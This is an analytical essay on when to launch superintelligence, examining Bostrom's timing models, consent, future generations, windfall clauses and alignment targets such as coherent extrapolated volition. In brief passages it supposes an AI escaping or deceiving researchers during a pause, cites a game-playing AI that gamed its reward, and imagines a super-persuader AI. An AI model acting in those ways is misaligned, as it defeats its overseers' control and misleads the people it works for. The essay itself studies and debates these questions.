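His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he assumes that the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07% a year and gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a chance x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

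(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below about 97%.

The general formula allows for quality of life. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be how good a year of life is before and after. Launching immediately is better for people now alive when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

If superintelligence did nothing about ageing, but people could expect to live another 60 years instead of 40, the limit would fall to about 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, it would rise to 67%. The 97% limit therefore depends mostly on the life expectancy of 1,400 years. Bostrom calls that figure conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. It is a conservative estimate of what a successful superintelligence could do, but it rests on the assumption that success would include a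 cure for ageing that reaches everyone.

### How long to wait

Few people want humanity to wait forever. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban with no end date, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, Bostrom notes. His second model therefore lets people choose when to launch. The chance of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed percentage each year as safety work proceeds. Meanwhile people go on dying at a rate of one in forty a year. If they launch after t years, their expected remaining years of life are

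E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

Here r is the rate at which the risk falls. If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, then r = −ln(1 − g). The first term is the years of life people get while they wait. The second term is the chance of living until the launch, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the 1,400 years.

The best time to launch is when the expected loss from waiting another year equals the expected gain. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers it to 45%, which raises the chance of a long life by five percentage points for everyone still alive. About 2.5% of people die during that year and lose their 50% chance, an average loss of about 1.25 points, so waiting is clearly better. Once the risk has fallen to about 19%, the gain and the loss are both about two points, and waiting any longer loses more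 than it gains. In general, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates before and after launch and r is the annual rate at which the risk falls. If the risk is already lower than that, people should launch immediately.

The table shows some of the best waiting times in Bostrom's model, with the results of a 3% yearly discount rate in brackets.

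| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None (none) | None (none) | None (never launch) | None (never launch) |
| 1% | None (none) | None (none) | None (29.1 years) | 14.3 years (75.8 years) |
| 10% | None (none) | 8.1 months (2.6 years) | 9.4 years (11.3 years) | 13.8 years (15.8 years) |
| 50% | 6.8 months (7.5 months) | 2.6 years (2.6 years) | 3.9 years (3.9 years) | 4.6 years (4.6 years) |
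| 90% | 8.2 months (8.2 months) | 1.3 years (1.3 years) | 1.7 years (1.7 years) | 1.9 years (1.9 years) |

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an earlier launch. If the risk starts at 50% and there is no discounting, the best wait is 9.4 years when the risk falls by 10% a year. If it falls by 90% a year, researchers have done most of the work in under two years, so there is little reason to wait longer. If it falls by only 1% a year, waiting saves fewer people than die in the meantime. This last result is uncomfortable because it treats researchers' slow progress on safety as a reason to give them less time. It follows from assuming that waiting has no other use. If people could use the time to find another way to extend life or another approach to AI, slow progress would be a weaker reason to go ahead.

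Discounting gives later years of life less weight because they are later. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years and one of 40 years is worth about 18, so a successful launch offers less than twice what people already have, instead of 35 times as much. When waiting brings no extra safety, the highest risk worth taking drops from 97% to about 44%. Someone who thinks that a healthy year in 2300 will be worth as much to the person living it as a year now is to us should reject the discount, and will then accept more risk. This choice changes the model's result so much that anyone who quotes the 97% should mention that it assumes no discounting.

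Bostrom then adds two refinements, keeping the 3% discount. The first is that life may be better after launch. If it is twice as good as life now, the best wait shortens from 11.3 to 6.7 years when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. No matter how good life might become, launching immediately at that rate of progress is best only if the risk is already below about 34%, because waiting would still improve the odds of reaching it. The second is that people may value additional years less when they already have many. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. Using estimates from health economics, he finds that this lengthens the wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years. Those estimates come from questions about ordinary lifespans, so applying them to lives of a thousand years is a guess. Even in this more cautious version of the model, people launch with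 about a one-in-five chance of extinction.

Some people think that about seventy years is a full life and that more would add little. On that view, the gain from superintelligence is much smaller, and the young have the most to lose from an early launch. Bostrom replies that extra years seem unattractive mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which he assumes superintelligence would relieve. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value staying alive, but it doesn't show that they would accept a substantial chance of everyone dying to live longer.

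### Reaching capability quickly and pausing late

Bostrom then lets the rate of safety progress vary over time. Before AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can examine it directly, run it under restrictions and use it to help with the research. He therefore expects a "safety windfall" just after AGI becomes available, followed by diminishing returns. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. After that, it falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years and 2% a year from then on.

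With those numbers and a 50% risk at the start, the best pause between having AGI and deploying it is 1.3 years, which is exactly how long it takes to collect the windfall. If people could also speed up the first stage, the best plan would be to skip the five years, get AGI now and still pause for 1.3 years. He bases his advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", on results like these. He means that developers should move quickly to AGI capability and then be ready to slow down before full deployment.

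The advice depends on the windfall, which he argues for but doesn't measure. People plausibly learn more about a system by having it than by imagining it. But in his models the catastrophe can happen only at launch. A sufficiently capable system might escape or deceive the researchers while they were still studying it, in which case reaching that stage sooner would also bring the danger sooner. He considers a world in which near-AGI systems double everyone's death rate, which makes the best pause shorter, but he leaves that danger out of his calculation of how fast to reach AGI. Even if everything goes as the scenario assumes, with five years of research followed by the best pause, the chance of extinction at launch is still about 20%.

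In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. Its risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, and researchers test it each time they have cut that risk by a fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time. The launch date then has to depend on the test results instead of being fixed in advance. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another scenario, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk. Tests this crude can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

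He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. It might come too early, leading people to decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. It might push the work towards less scrupulous developers or, through an exemption for national security, into the military. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance explosively when the pause ended. Or a temporary pause could become permanent because each year's decision-makers preferred to wait a little longer.

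These dangers vary with the type of pause. A leading developer that uses its lead to work on safety needs no new enforcement agency, and its pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive, but says that nobody knows who is ahead and that any lead is only a few months, which is too short for most of the pauses in his tables. A government could impose a longer pause, though with more risk that it would become political or outlast its purpose. An international ban with inspections would leave fewer places for the work to continue in secret, but it might become permanent. He thinks a rule that allowed AGI once it met safety standards might be better in theory than a ban, but doubts that anyone could write the standards precisely enough. Reducing one danger can increase another, since a pause weak enough to avoid becoming permanent is easier to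 evade. Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of these dangers are, so his list is a reason to design a pause carefully but doesn't establish that pausing is worse than continuing.

### Who takes the risk and who gets the years

The go/no-go model uses average life expectancy, and one of the paper's readers found a disturbing consequence. Bostrom says in a footnote that the chance of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. In the model, killing 97% of people now and giving the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years is therefore exactly as good as a 97% chance that everybody dies and a 3% chance that everybody lives for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the killing monstrous. Yet the gamble seems even worse to anyone who cares at all about future generations, because the 3% who survive the killing could have descendants.

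Bostrom replied that the go/no-go model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing people might differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers were the same, and that the offer would leave the survivors and the dead with very unequal lives. The first reply is fair, but his later models have the same problem with smaller numbers. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, then under the basic timing model people would launch while it is still 32%, and the equivalent offer is to kill a third of humanity for the benefit of the rest. The distinction between killing and allowing is more helpful to a government deciding whether to ban a technology than to the company that launches it, because the company would be doing more than allowing it.

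Averages also hide how the benefits are distributed, which matters for the common good principle. Bostrom puts the question of who would benefit most outside the scope of his paper. Suppose that only a tenth of people got the 1,400 years and everyone else kept their 40. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, so the go/no-go test would still allow a risk of up to 77%, even though nine-tenths of humanity would be risking their lives for nothing. Unless the builder has credibly committed to sharing the benefits, a launch can therefore pass the test when most people have no reason to accept any risk.

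Delay also harms some people more than others. Someone who is old or seriously ill may not live to see a later launch, and someone who is poor or miserable has less to lose from an early one. Bostrom argues that if policy gives extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice recommend, the best launch date is earlier. He expects concern for relatives to roughly cancel out, since people worried about their grandchildren would prefer more delay and those worried about their parents would prefer less.

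In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that nobody has asked these people whether they accept the risk. He doubts that the average person would take even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000, and he thinks it paternalistic to assume that they would if they understood their own interests. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, which he thinks goes a bit too far. But he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom never mentions consent.

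Bostrom answered a similar complaint in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by saying that he was examining the trade-offs, whoever ought to decide. A patient makes the final decision about surgery, he said, but still benefits from an analysis of the risks. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but the surgery comparison has a weakness. A patient who consents to an operation risks only their own life, while the few people who decide to build superintelligence would risk everyone's, including the lives of those who would rather live out their forty years.

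### Life extension without superintelligence

Bostrom's main tables assume that death rates stay where they are until superintelligence arrives. Several critics asked about other ways to live longer, since people could wait for safer AI without losing their chance at a long life if ordinary medicine could slow ageing. Bostrom accepts this and gives an example. If people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, because no more people would die during that wait than during a ten-year wait now.

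He also ran the multi-stage model on the assumption that death rates fall to one in 1,400 as soon as AGI becomes available. With AGI available now and a 50% risk, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years if the discount rate is 1.5% instead of 3%. The critics object that he treats this fall in death rates as a variation and never estimates how likely it is, although he models safety progress in detail. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he replied that longevity medicine has progressed slowly so far. AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he takes as another reason to pause as late as possible. He thought freezing bodies for later revival faced formidable social obstacles, since hardly anyone signs up for it.

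The critics are right that the tables overstate the harm of delay if there is a decent chance of such medicine, though nobody knows how large that chance is. Every advance against ageing also makes waiting less harmful, so people who want a long halt would strengthen their case by funding that research.

### Adding people who do not exist yet

Leaving out future people affects the paper's results more than anything else in it. One reader reran the basic timing model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's best wait is eight months, which gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Someone willing to accept 1,008 years could wait 11 years instead, which would reduce the risk from about 19% to about 6%. In every case the reader tried, the same sacrifice would allow at least four more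 years of waiting. The method is crude, as the reader admitted, but it shows how quickly the case for hurrying weakens when people care even modestly about future generations.

In the discussion, Bostrom said that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct or endorse it overall. He thinks it deserves some weight alongside other views, and that it is useful to work out what each one implies. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who may live in future millennia. Other participants answered that governments do plan for distant generations when they bury nuclear waste, and that hardly any politician would be indifferent to human extinction. Häggström suspects that restricting the analysis to the person-affecting view gives Bostrom deniability, since he can disown a reckless recommendation as merely the result of a calculation. That suspicion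 seems a little harsh, because philosophers often explore views they don't hold. But policymakers are likely to remember the surgery analogy and forget that the analysis was restricted to this one view.

Bostrom himself had made the best-known case for accepting delay. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003) he argued that a civilisation that spread through space could support so many people for so long that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. On this impersonal view, a century's delay matters very little as long as humanity survives it.

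In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how many years a planner should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same small risk of extinction every year. A risk of 1% a year adds up to about one chance in three over forty years. As Bostrom summarises the result, the best length of time depends heavily on how fast additional income loses its value. If people who are already rich gain little from becoming richer, the planner should stop early, but if the AI also reduces death rates, the planner can accept a much greater total risk. For people who already live comfortably, most of the case for running a large risk therefore has to come from saving lives.

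Delay is still risky on the impersonal view, because superintelligence might prevent other dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others, and tends to increase it otherwise. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) argues that people should launch AGI when another year of safety work would raise the chance of success by no more than the yearly chance of another catastrophe.

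Suppose again that the risk from superintelligence is 50% and falls by 10% a year. Suppose also that other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and that a successful superintelligence would remove them. Under Binder's rule, people should wait about 38 years and launch when the risk is about 1%. If the yearly chance from other dangers were 1%, people should wait about 17 years and launch at about 9%. In Bostrom's basic person-affecting model, they would wait 9.4 years and launch at 19%.

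Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, so the impersonal view doesn't require near-certainty. He also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk than that. He drew the worrying conclusion that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because a builder who thinks mainly about his own lifespan may respond to a safer method by launching sooner, while the risk is still too high for everyone who might come later.

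## Deciding whose interests count as humanity's

Counting future people can change the best launch date by decades, so a principle that requires builders to serve "humanity" needs to specify whose interests count. It also needs rules for weighing those interests when they conflict and for sharing the gains. Two governments could agree on every technical fact and still disagree about whether to build because they chose different rules.

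### Future people, animals and digital minds

The narrowest plausible membership rule counts only people alive now. Bostrom and colleagues propose a slightly broader one, under which everyone alive when superintelligence arrives, and anyone else its arrival could harm, should share in the benefit. That covers a child born ten years later into a dictatorship. It less clearly covers people who are never born because everyone died, since they would never exist to be harmed. The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026), an appeal against an AI arms race, refers to responsibility towards "present and future generations", which is unclear in the same way. A drafter can resolve this by separating the duty to leave later people a decent world from the duty to ensure that later people exist. Only someone who accepts the second duty is committed to the very long waits of the impersonal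 view.

Animals can suffer too, though a literal reading of "humanity" excludes them. AI systems are the hardest case, because nobody knows whether any of them will feel anything. Bostrom and colleagues use the term "mind crime" for computations that are wrong in themselves, for instance because they create and mistreat a mind that can suffer. Developers could do this by accident, since they often create large numbers of agents during training and don't know how sophisticated an agent has to be before it has experiences. A digital mind would have no face or voice to show distress, and many people would find concern for it silly, as many once found laws against cruelty to animals. Because digital minds would be easy to copy, the number of victims could be enormous.

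The best argument for including machine minds is that if torturing a woman is wrong because of what she feels, making a machine feel the same thing would be just as wrong. Anyone who thinks only humans count has to explain why species makes the difference. Slave owners also thought it obvious that some people's interests didn't count. The argument applies only to machines that have experiences, so it gives no reason to include a very clever machine that feels nothing.

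### Hendrycks's charge against AI companies

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, thinks utilitarian reasoning has become dangerous. Utilitarianism is the view that people should bring about as much wellbeing as possible, whoever has it. If machines could get more wellbeing out of the same resources than humans can, a utilitarian might prefer a universe full of blissful machines to one with people in it. Hendrycks fears that utilitarians at AI companies would risk human extinction to create such a universe. He cites an estimate by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and that another 5% accept it because they think AI will be fitter to survive.

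These are one person's estimates. Hendrycks also points to ties between staff at Anthropic and other companies and effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible. The ties show that utilitarian ideas are familiar in those companies, but he concedes that perhaps none of these people would endorse extinction. He worries about how they would act in a dilemma. If the public voted to limit the power of AI systems, an employee who believed that this sacrificed a vast amount of future wellbeing might release a system capable of taking over. Hendrycks names a philosopher, Matthew Adelstein, who argues for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs". That is some evidence that people hold the view, but much weaker evidence that an employee would defy a vote because of it.

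Counting the interests of AI systems doesn't by itself justify replacing people. That also requires believing that creating happy new beings makes up for killing existing ones, and hardly anyone believes this about people. Having a second child would not make up for killing the first. Even a utilitarian who does believe it has a reason to wait, because a superintelligence with the wrong goal would probably fill the universe with paperclips instead of happy machines. Such a utilitarian could also spare humanity while giving up very little, since the machines would still have 99.9% of all resources if people kept a thousandth.

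Hendrycks replies that nobody can control outcomes so precisely, and that people may eventually have to choose between guaranteeing human survival and maximizing total wellbeing. This objection is fair, but a drafter can meet it by saying in the principle that builders must consider the interests of any AI system that has them, but may not kill or disempower people for that system's sake. Hendrycks could probably accept this, since he allows that humanity might extend moral consideration to AI systems without letting them take over. He proposes instead that the government block utilitarian influence inside AI companies. That seems worse, because checking what employees do is easier and fairer than checking what they believe.

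### What the Pro-Human AI Declaration rules out

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has more than 900 signatories, including Yoshua Bengio and the political strategist Steve Bannon. They agree that AI "should serve humanity, not the reverse", and reject an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. The text doesn't define humanity, but one of its 33 principles rules out legal personhood for AI systems and adds that they "should not be designed such that they deserve personhood".

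The second half of that principle implies that a machine could deserve personhood, since otherwise there would be no need to forbid designing one that does. This is quite a clever way to avoid the conflict, because if nobody builds such a system, nobody has to weigh its interests against ours. But the ban covers only deliberate design. If a system that deserved personhood emerged by accident, the first half would deny it that status anyway. The signatories could still protect it from cruelty, as many countries protect animals that are not legal persons, but the declaration includes no such protection.

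Giving digital minds political rights is risky because a digital citizen might copy itself a million times before an election. Bostrom and colleagues argue that a democracy would then have three options: deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new persons, or let voting power go to whoever can pay for the most copies. A drafter can avoid some of this trouble by treating interests separately from votes, as societies already do for babies, whose interests count even though they can't vote.

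### Weighing one person's interests against another's

Even if the drafter counts the interests of all human beings, alive now or later, those interests will still conflict, and there are at least three ways to weigh them.

- Equal weight: a benefit counts the same whoever gets it.
- Priority to the worst off: a benefit counts for more if it goes to someone who has less.
- Special duties: a government may give extra weight to its own citizens.

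Some proposals combine these. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes a planned fund whose assets would belong to all of humanity but which would pay a basic income to the poorest first, steadily raising the lowest incomes. Special duties are more popular in American politics. According to the Windfall Trust's *Brief #12*, Senator Bernie Sanders wants to tax AI companies' equity and President Trump is exploring voluntary government stakes in them. Both approaches would share the gains with American citizens, and the brief notes that both raise questions about inequality between countries. In October 2026 Elon Musk promised a share of SpaceX, his rocket and AI company, to "every kid in America", which would leave the girl in Azerbaijan with nothing, though she bears the same risk as a child in Ohio. The Los Angeles Times, in *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public*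 (2026), valued the pledge at close to $11 billion.

Governments have special duties to their own citizens, but these duties have limits. A town may spend its taxes on its own schools, but it may not dump its waste in the next town's river. Similarly, a government may give its citizens more of what it owns, but it needs a different argument to justify exposing foreigners to a risk of death.

Hendrycks recommends Eigenism, a theory in which people give more weight to the wellbeing of those they are more closely connected to. This fits how parents feel about their children, but it is less attractive as a rule for superintelligence because the builders are most closely connected to colleagues and compatriots, who already stand to gain most. The Future of Life Institute avoids the issue in its announcement of the Pro-Human declaration, which includes a call for AI to serve "the good of the American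 worker, and the common good". These two goods may well coincide, but a weighting rule is needed for cases where they conflict.

### When a state builds for its own security

A state that builds superintelligence for its own security can sincerely claim to serve humanity. Its leaders may believe that a brutal rival will otherwise build it first and leave everyone worse off. They may also expect the resulting medicines and inventions to spread to other countries. Bostrom and colleagues provide a respectable argument for one actor having a large lead. If superintelligence led to cheap weapons that could destroy humanity, somebody might need enough power to stop people from making them. But the rival's leaders can reason the same way just as sincerely, which leads both states to race.

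Asilomar Principle 23 requires that superintelligence be developed for the benefit of all humanity rather than "one state or organization", but it doesn't limit who may build it. A government could build superintelligence under the principle if the system really served everyone, including the people of rival states. It could even give its own citizens a larger share of the benefits, since the principle doesn't require equal shares. But it could not build the system to gain a lasting advantage over other countries, with any benefit to them being incidental.

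A government is building an AI system for itself if it would not build the system when doing so gave it no advantage over its rivals, and would not accept a rival building the same system on the same terms. This is true even if its leaders sincerely believe they are serving humanity. The government might still be right that the alternative is worse, but then it should defend the project as self-defence rather than as serving the common good.

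### Sharing the gains

Bostrom and colleagues ask how the prospect of superintelligence should shift people's views, whatever those views are now, rather than arguing for one theory of justice. They look for changes that people with very different starting points have reason to accept. They call this method a "vector field", after the maps that use arrows to show which way the wind blows at each point. They arrive at three aims for who gets what.

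The first, universal benefit, means that everyone who bears the risk, including the girl in Azerbaijan, should get a share of the benefits. The second, continuity, means avoiding a sudden concentration or reshuffling of wealth and power. The third, epsilon-magnanimity, is named after the letter mathematicians use for a tiny quantity. If a state became so rich that 0.1% of its income could give everyone in the world an excellent life, giving 0.1% rather than nothing would matter enormously, while giving 10% rather than 1% might matter much less. By the same reasoning, a planner who cares only a little about animals may allow factory farming in a poor society because it makes meat cheap, but should restrict it once society can easily afford the alternative.

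Epsilon-magnanimity makes some of the membership dispute less urgent, because including more beings costs the rich so little. But it works only where cost is the main objection, so it can't settle who holds power. It also fails if the number of claimants can grow without limit. A state that guaranteed an income to every digital mind would go bankrupt once somebody made enough copies, so Bostrom and colleagues suggest that anyone creating a new mind might first have to set aside enough to support it.

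The windfall clause is the most detailed proposal for putting universal benefit into practice. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a commitment an AI company makes in advance to donate much of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity. The longer report of the same name (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) suggests 1% of the world's total economic output as a rough threshold for a windfall. The rates work like income tax brackets, with a small payment due below that threshold to get everyone used to the system. The table shows what a company would owe if it made $5 trillion in 2060, when world output might be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

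| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The total is $488.12 billion, just under a tenth of the profit. How much each person would get depends on the weighting rule. An equal split among eight billion people would give each about $61. If all of it went to one group, the poorest tenth would get about $610 each, or America's 73 million children nearly $6,700 each.

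No company has come close to owing that much. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of world output, too low to owe anything. That makes the promise cheap to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues put the present cost at about $650 million for a company that, in 2019, had a 1% chance of such profits by 2060 and would then owe the $488 billion every year forever. This low cost is also their main reason for thinking that American company law allows directors to agree to the promise. If the chance of such profits rose to 10%, the cost would be about $6.5 billion and shareholders would be more likely to object, so a company that means to sign should do so early.

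Some people would rather governments taxed the windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this might be better overall, but taxes mainly benefit the citizens of the country that collects them, while a clause could send money anywhere. They also worry that companies would evade the clause through loopholes and creative accounting. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that if a chief executive controls where the money goes, a clause could shift perhaps half the profits from investors to the executive's control, which gives executives another reason to race. An independent body that receives and distributes the money would largely solve this, and O'Keefe and colleagues include one in their design.

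In October 2026 Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, if its stockholders approve. Those shares would be worth $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion, which the Los Angeles Times gives as a possible upper figure, and the company would not have to wait for a windfall to provide them. But the fund would belong to the company, and Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that AI companies have not yet resolved who will choose the beneficiaries. Until they do, nobody can tell whether such a plan benefits all of humanity or only part of it.

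*The Windfall Clause* bases part of its case on the risks that humanity will have borne. *Democratising AI* (2023) adds that the public has also contributed, since companies trained their systems on what people have written and made over centuries. The two reasons lead to different shares. If payment is for contribution, a novelist may deserve more than a farmer who has never put anything online, but if it is for risk, they deserve the same.

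### Whether people may be overruled for their own good

Sharing the gains doesn't help someone who would rather not take the risk. Suppose Bostrom is right that a launch would raise a woman's life expectancy, and she still refuses. May the builders go ahead because they expect her to gain?

One argument for overruling someone who does not consent to the risks of superintelligence is that people impose risks on one another all the time. Planes fly over houses without each resident's permission, and if everyone had a veto, nobody could build a power station. A veto would also harm those who want to go ahead, such as a man dying of a disease that superintelligence might cure, who has not consented to the delay.

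But the risks that people accept without being asked are usually small, and most people both impose them and benefit from them. A risk of extinction created by a few companies is neither small nor mutual. The woman may also gain years of life, which Bostrom counts as a benefit, and still be worse off by her own standards. In his surgery comparison, doctors could not operate on a competent patient who refused, even if they were sure the operation would extend her life.

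A collective decision is better than either a universal veto or the builders' own judgement. People who lose a fair vote have at least had a say, and they can try to change the result. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* takes a similar position, opposing the transformation of society by "unilateral corporate or government decree". In a poll published with the declaration, 69% of 1,004 likely American voters wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe, which makes it hard for an American company to claim that its public has agreed. Even if Americans voted to allow superintelligence, the vote would bind only them, and they are about 4% of the people at risk.

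Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", an AI system that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. Consent would mean little if such a system had campaigned for it, so they suggest consent might be valid only if people had a qualified AI adviser of their own. It would be simpler to hold the vote before anyone builds a super-persuader.

Future generations, young children and animals can't vote, so someone would have to speak for them. No existing institution could consult the whole world either. Requiring most of humanity to agree would therefore mean a long delay, which would harm the old and the sick.

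## Deciding what it means to serve those interests

Suppose everyone agrees whose interests count, and a large majority of those people vote to tell a superintelligence to end all work. A builder who wants to serve them still has to decide how to handle the request, because they may not have thought it through. Alignment can mean doing what people intend or doing what is good for them, and here the two may conflict.

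### Six possible targets

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, distinguishes six targets for alignment in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). The table shows how a system aligned to each might respond to the vote.

| Target | What guides the system | What it might do |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The literal words | Stop everyone working, including people who grow vegetables for fun |
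| Expressed intentions | What people meant | Take over the jobs people do for money and pay everyone an income |
| Revealed preferences | What people's behaviour suggests they want | End only the jobs that people tend to leave once they can afford to |
| Informed preferences | What people would want if they were rational and informed | Cut the working week to ten hours, if people would find complete leisure dull |
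| Interests | What is objectively best for people | Keep some people in jobs they want to leave, because they need the company |
| Values | What the system morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | End the jobs, but let the minority who want to work carry on |

Hardly any researcher wants a system that takes instructions literally, as when King Midas was granted his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. Similarly, an AI system trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game circled to collect points and never finished the race. A system that follows people's intentions avoids this sort of mistake, but people can intend something foolish or cruel. A superintelligence might also act too quickly for anyone to direct it continuously, so it would need sensible defaults for situations nobody had thought about.

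Behaviour is hard to interpret. A nurse who works six days a week may love her job or need the money. And no one has yet chosen whether to work in a world where machines do everything, so there is no behaviour to learn from about that choice. Gabriel also cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that people who have had hard lives may learn to want less. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, since someone may click on a link without benefiting from it.

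Informed preferences, meaning what a person would want under ideal conditions, correct for ignorance. But nobody can observe them, so someone has to work them out. They can also be malicious, because a well-informed and perfectly logical person can still want to hurt his neighbour.

Interests do better on both counts. People disagree less about what makes a life go well than about most moral questions, and nearly everyone would include health, shelter, education, relationships and some control over their own life. Including control complicates the work example, because keeping a man in his job for the sake of companionship takes some of it away. Interests also don't settle what one person may suffer for another's benefit. Gabriel's example is that punishing an innocent scapegoat would be wrong even if it prevented violence and served the society's collective interest.

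Gabriel prefers values, mainly because they can combine the other targets. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for instance, lets people do as they like unless they harm someone else. Gabriel looks for a fair way to choose these values rather than trying to find the true moral theory and build it in. He thinks that would be a mistake, because even someone who had found the theory couldn't convince everyone else and would end up imposing it on them. He suggests three ways to choose: relying on values that people around the world already share, such as human rights; asking what people would choose if they didn't know who they were; and adding up people's views or letting them vote.

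Human rights would stop the system from forcing people to work or to starve, but they don't settle whether to end paid work. The second method does better here, because people who didn't know whether they loved or hated their jobs would probably want to be free to stop or carry on. But nobody can really be in that position, so a builder who uses the method is guessing what people would say.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

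Eliezer Yudkowsky had already proposed a more elaborate version of informed preferences in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a superintelligence would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wish they were. It would act on those wishes only where they agree. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A doesn't help him.

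In a harder example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people, but in fact he hates Steve. He also believes hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition because the man Fred wants to become would be horrified by it.

When combining everyone's wishes, Yudkowsky's system would give less weight to those that are hard to predict, contradict themselves or would make no sense to the person as they are today. A weak, confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. The system would also need less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen. If, on reflection, most people would mildly favour ending paid work but a tenth would firmly oppose it, the system might not end it. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, it would call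 a programmer or shut down safely instead of guessing.

Yudkowsky meant CEV only as a starting point. The system would use it to work out what procedure people would want, and could then replace CEV with that procedure. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he considered the idea obsolete almost immediately. In the essay itself, he makes a narrower correction. He had confused a procedure for getting started with a description of a nice world to live in, and decided that his rules about agreement mostly belonged to the description. That leaves it unclear how much agreement the starting procedure needs.

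The main reason to specify a goal indirectly like this is that its writers may be wrong about ethics. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that since no ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, most philosophers must be wrong. Societies have been wrong too, and a system built in 1800 to preserve the values of its time might have preserved slavery. Bostrom also suggested in 2003 that, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking, a superintelligence could easily do it better than humans, though its designers would still choose its original motivations. Tarleton (2010), in a report also called *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, therefore recommends building a system to discover what goals people would want on reflection rather than programming in a particular moral theory.

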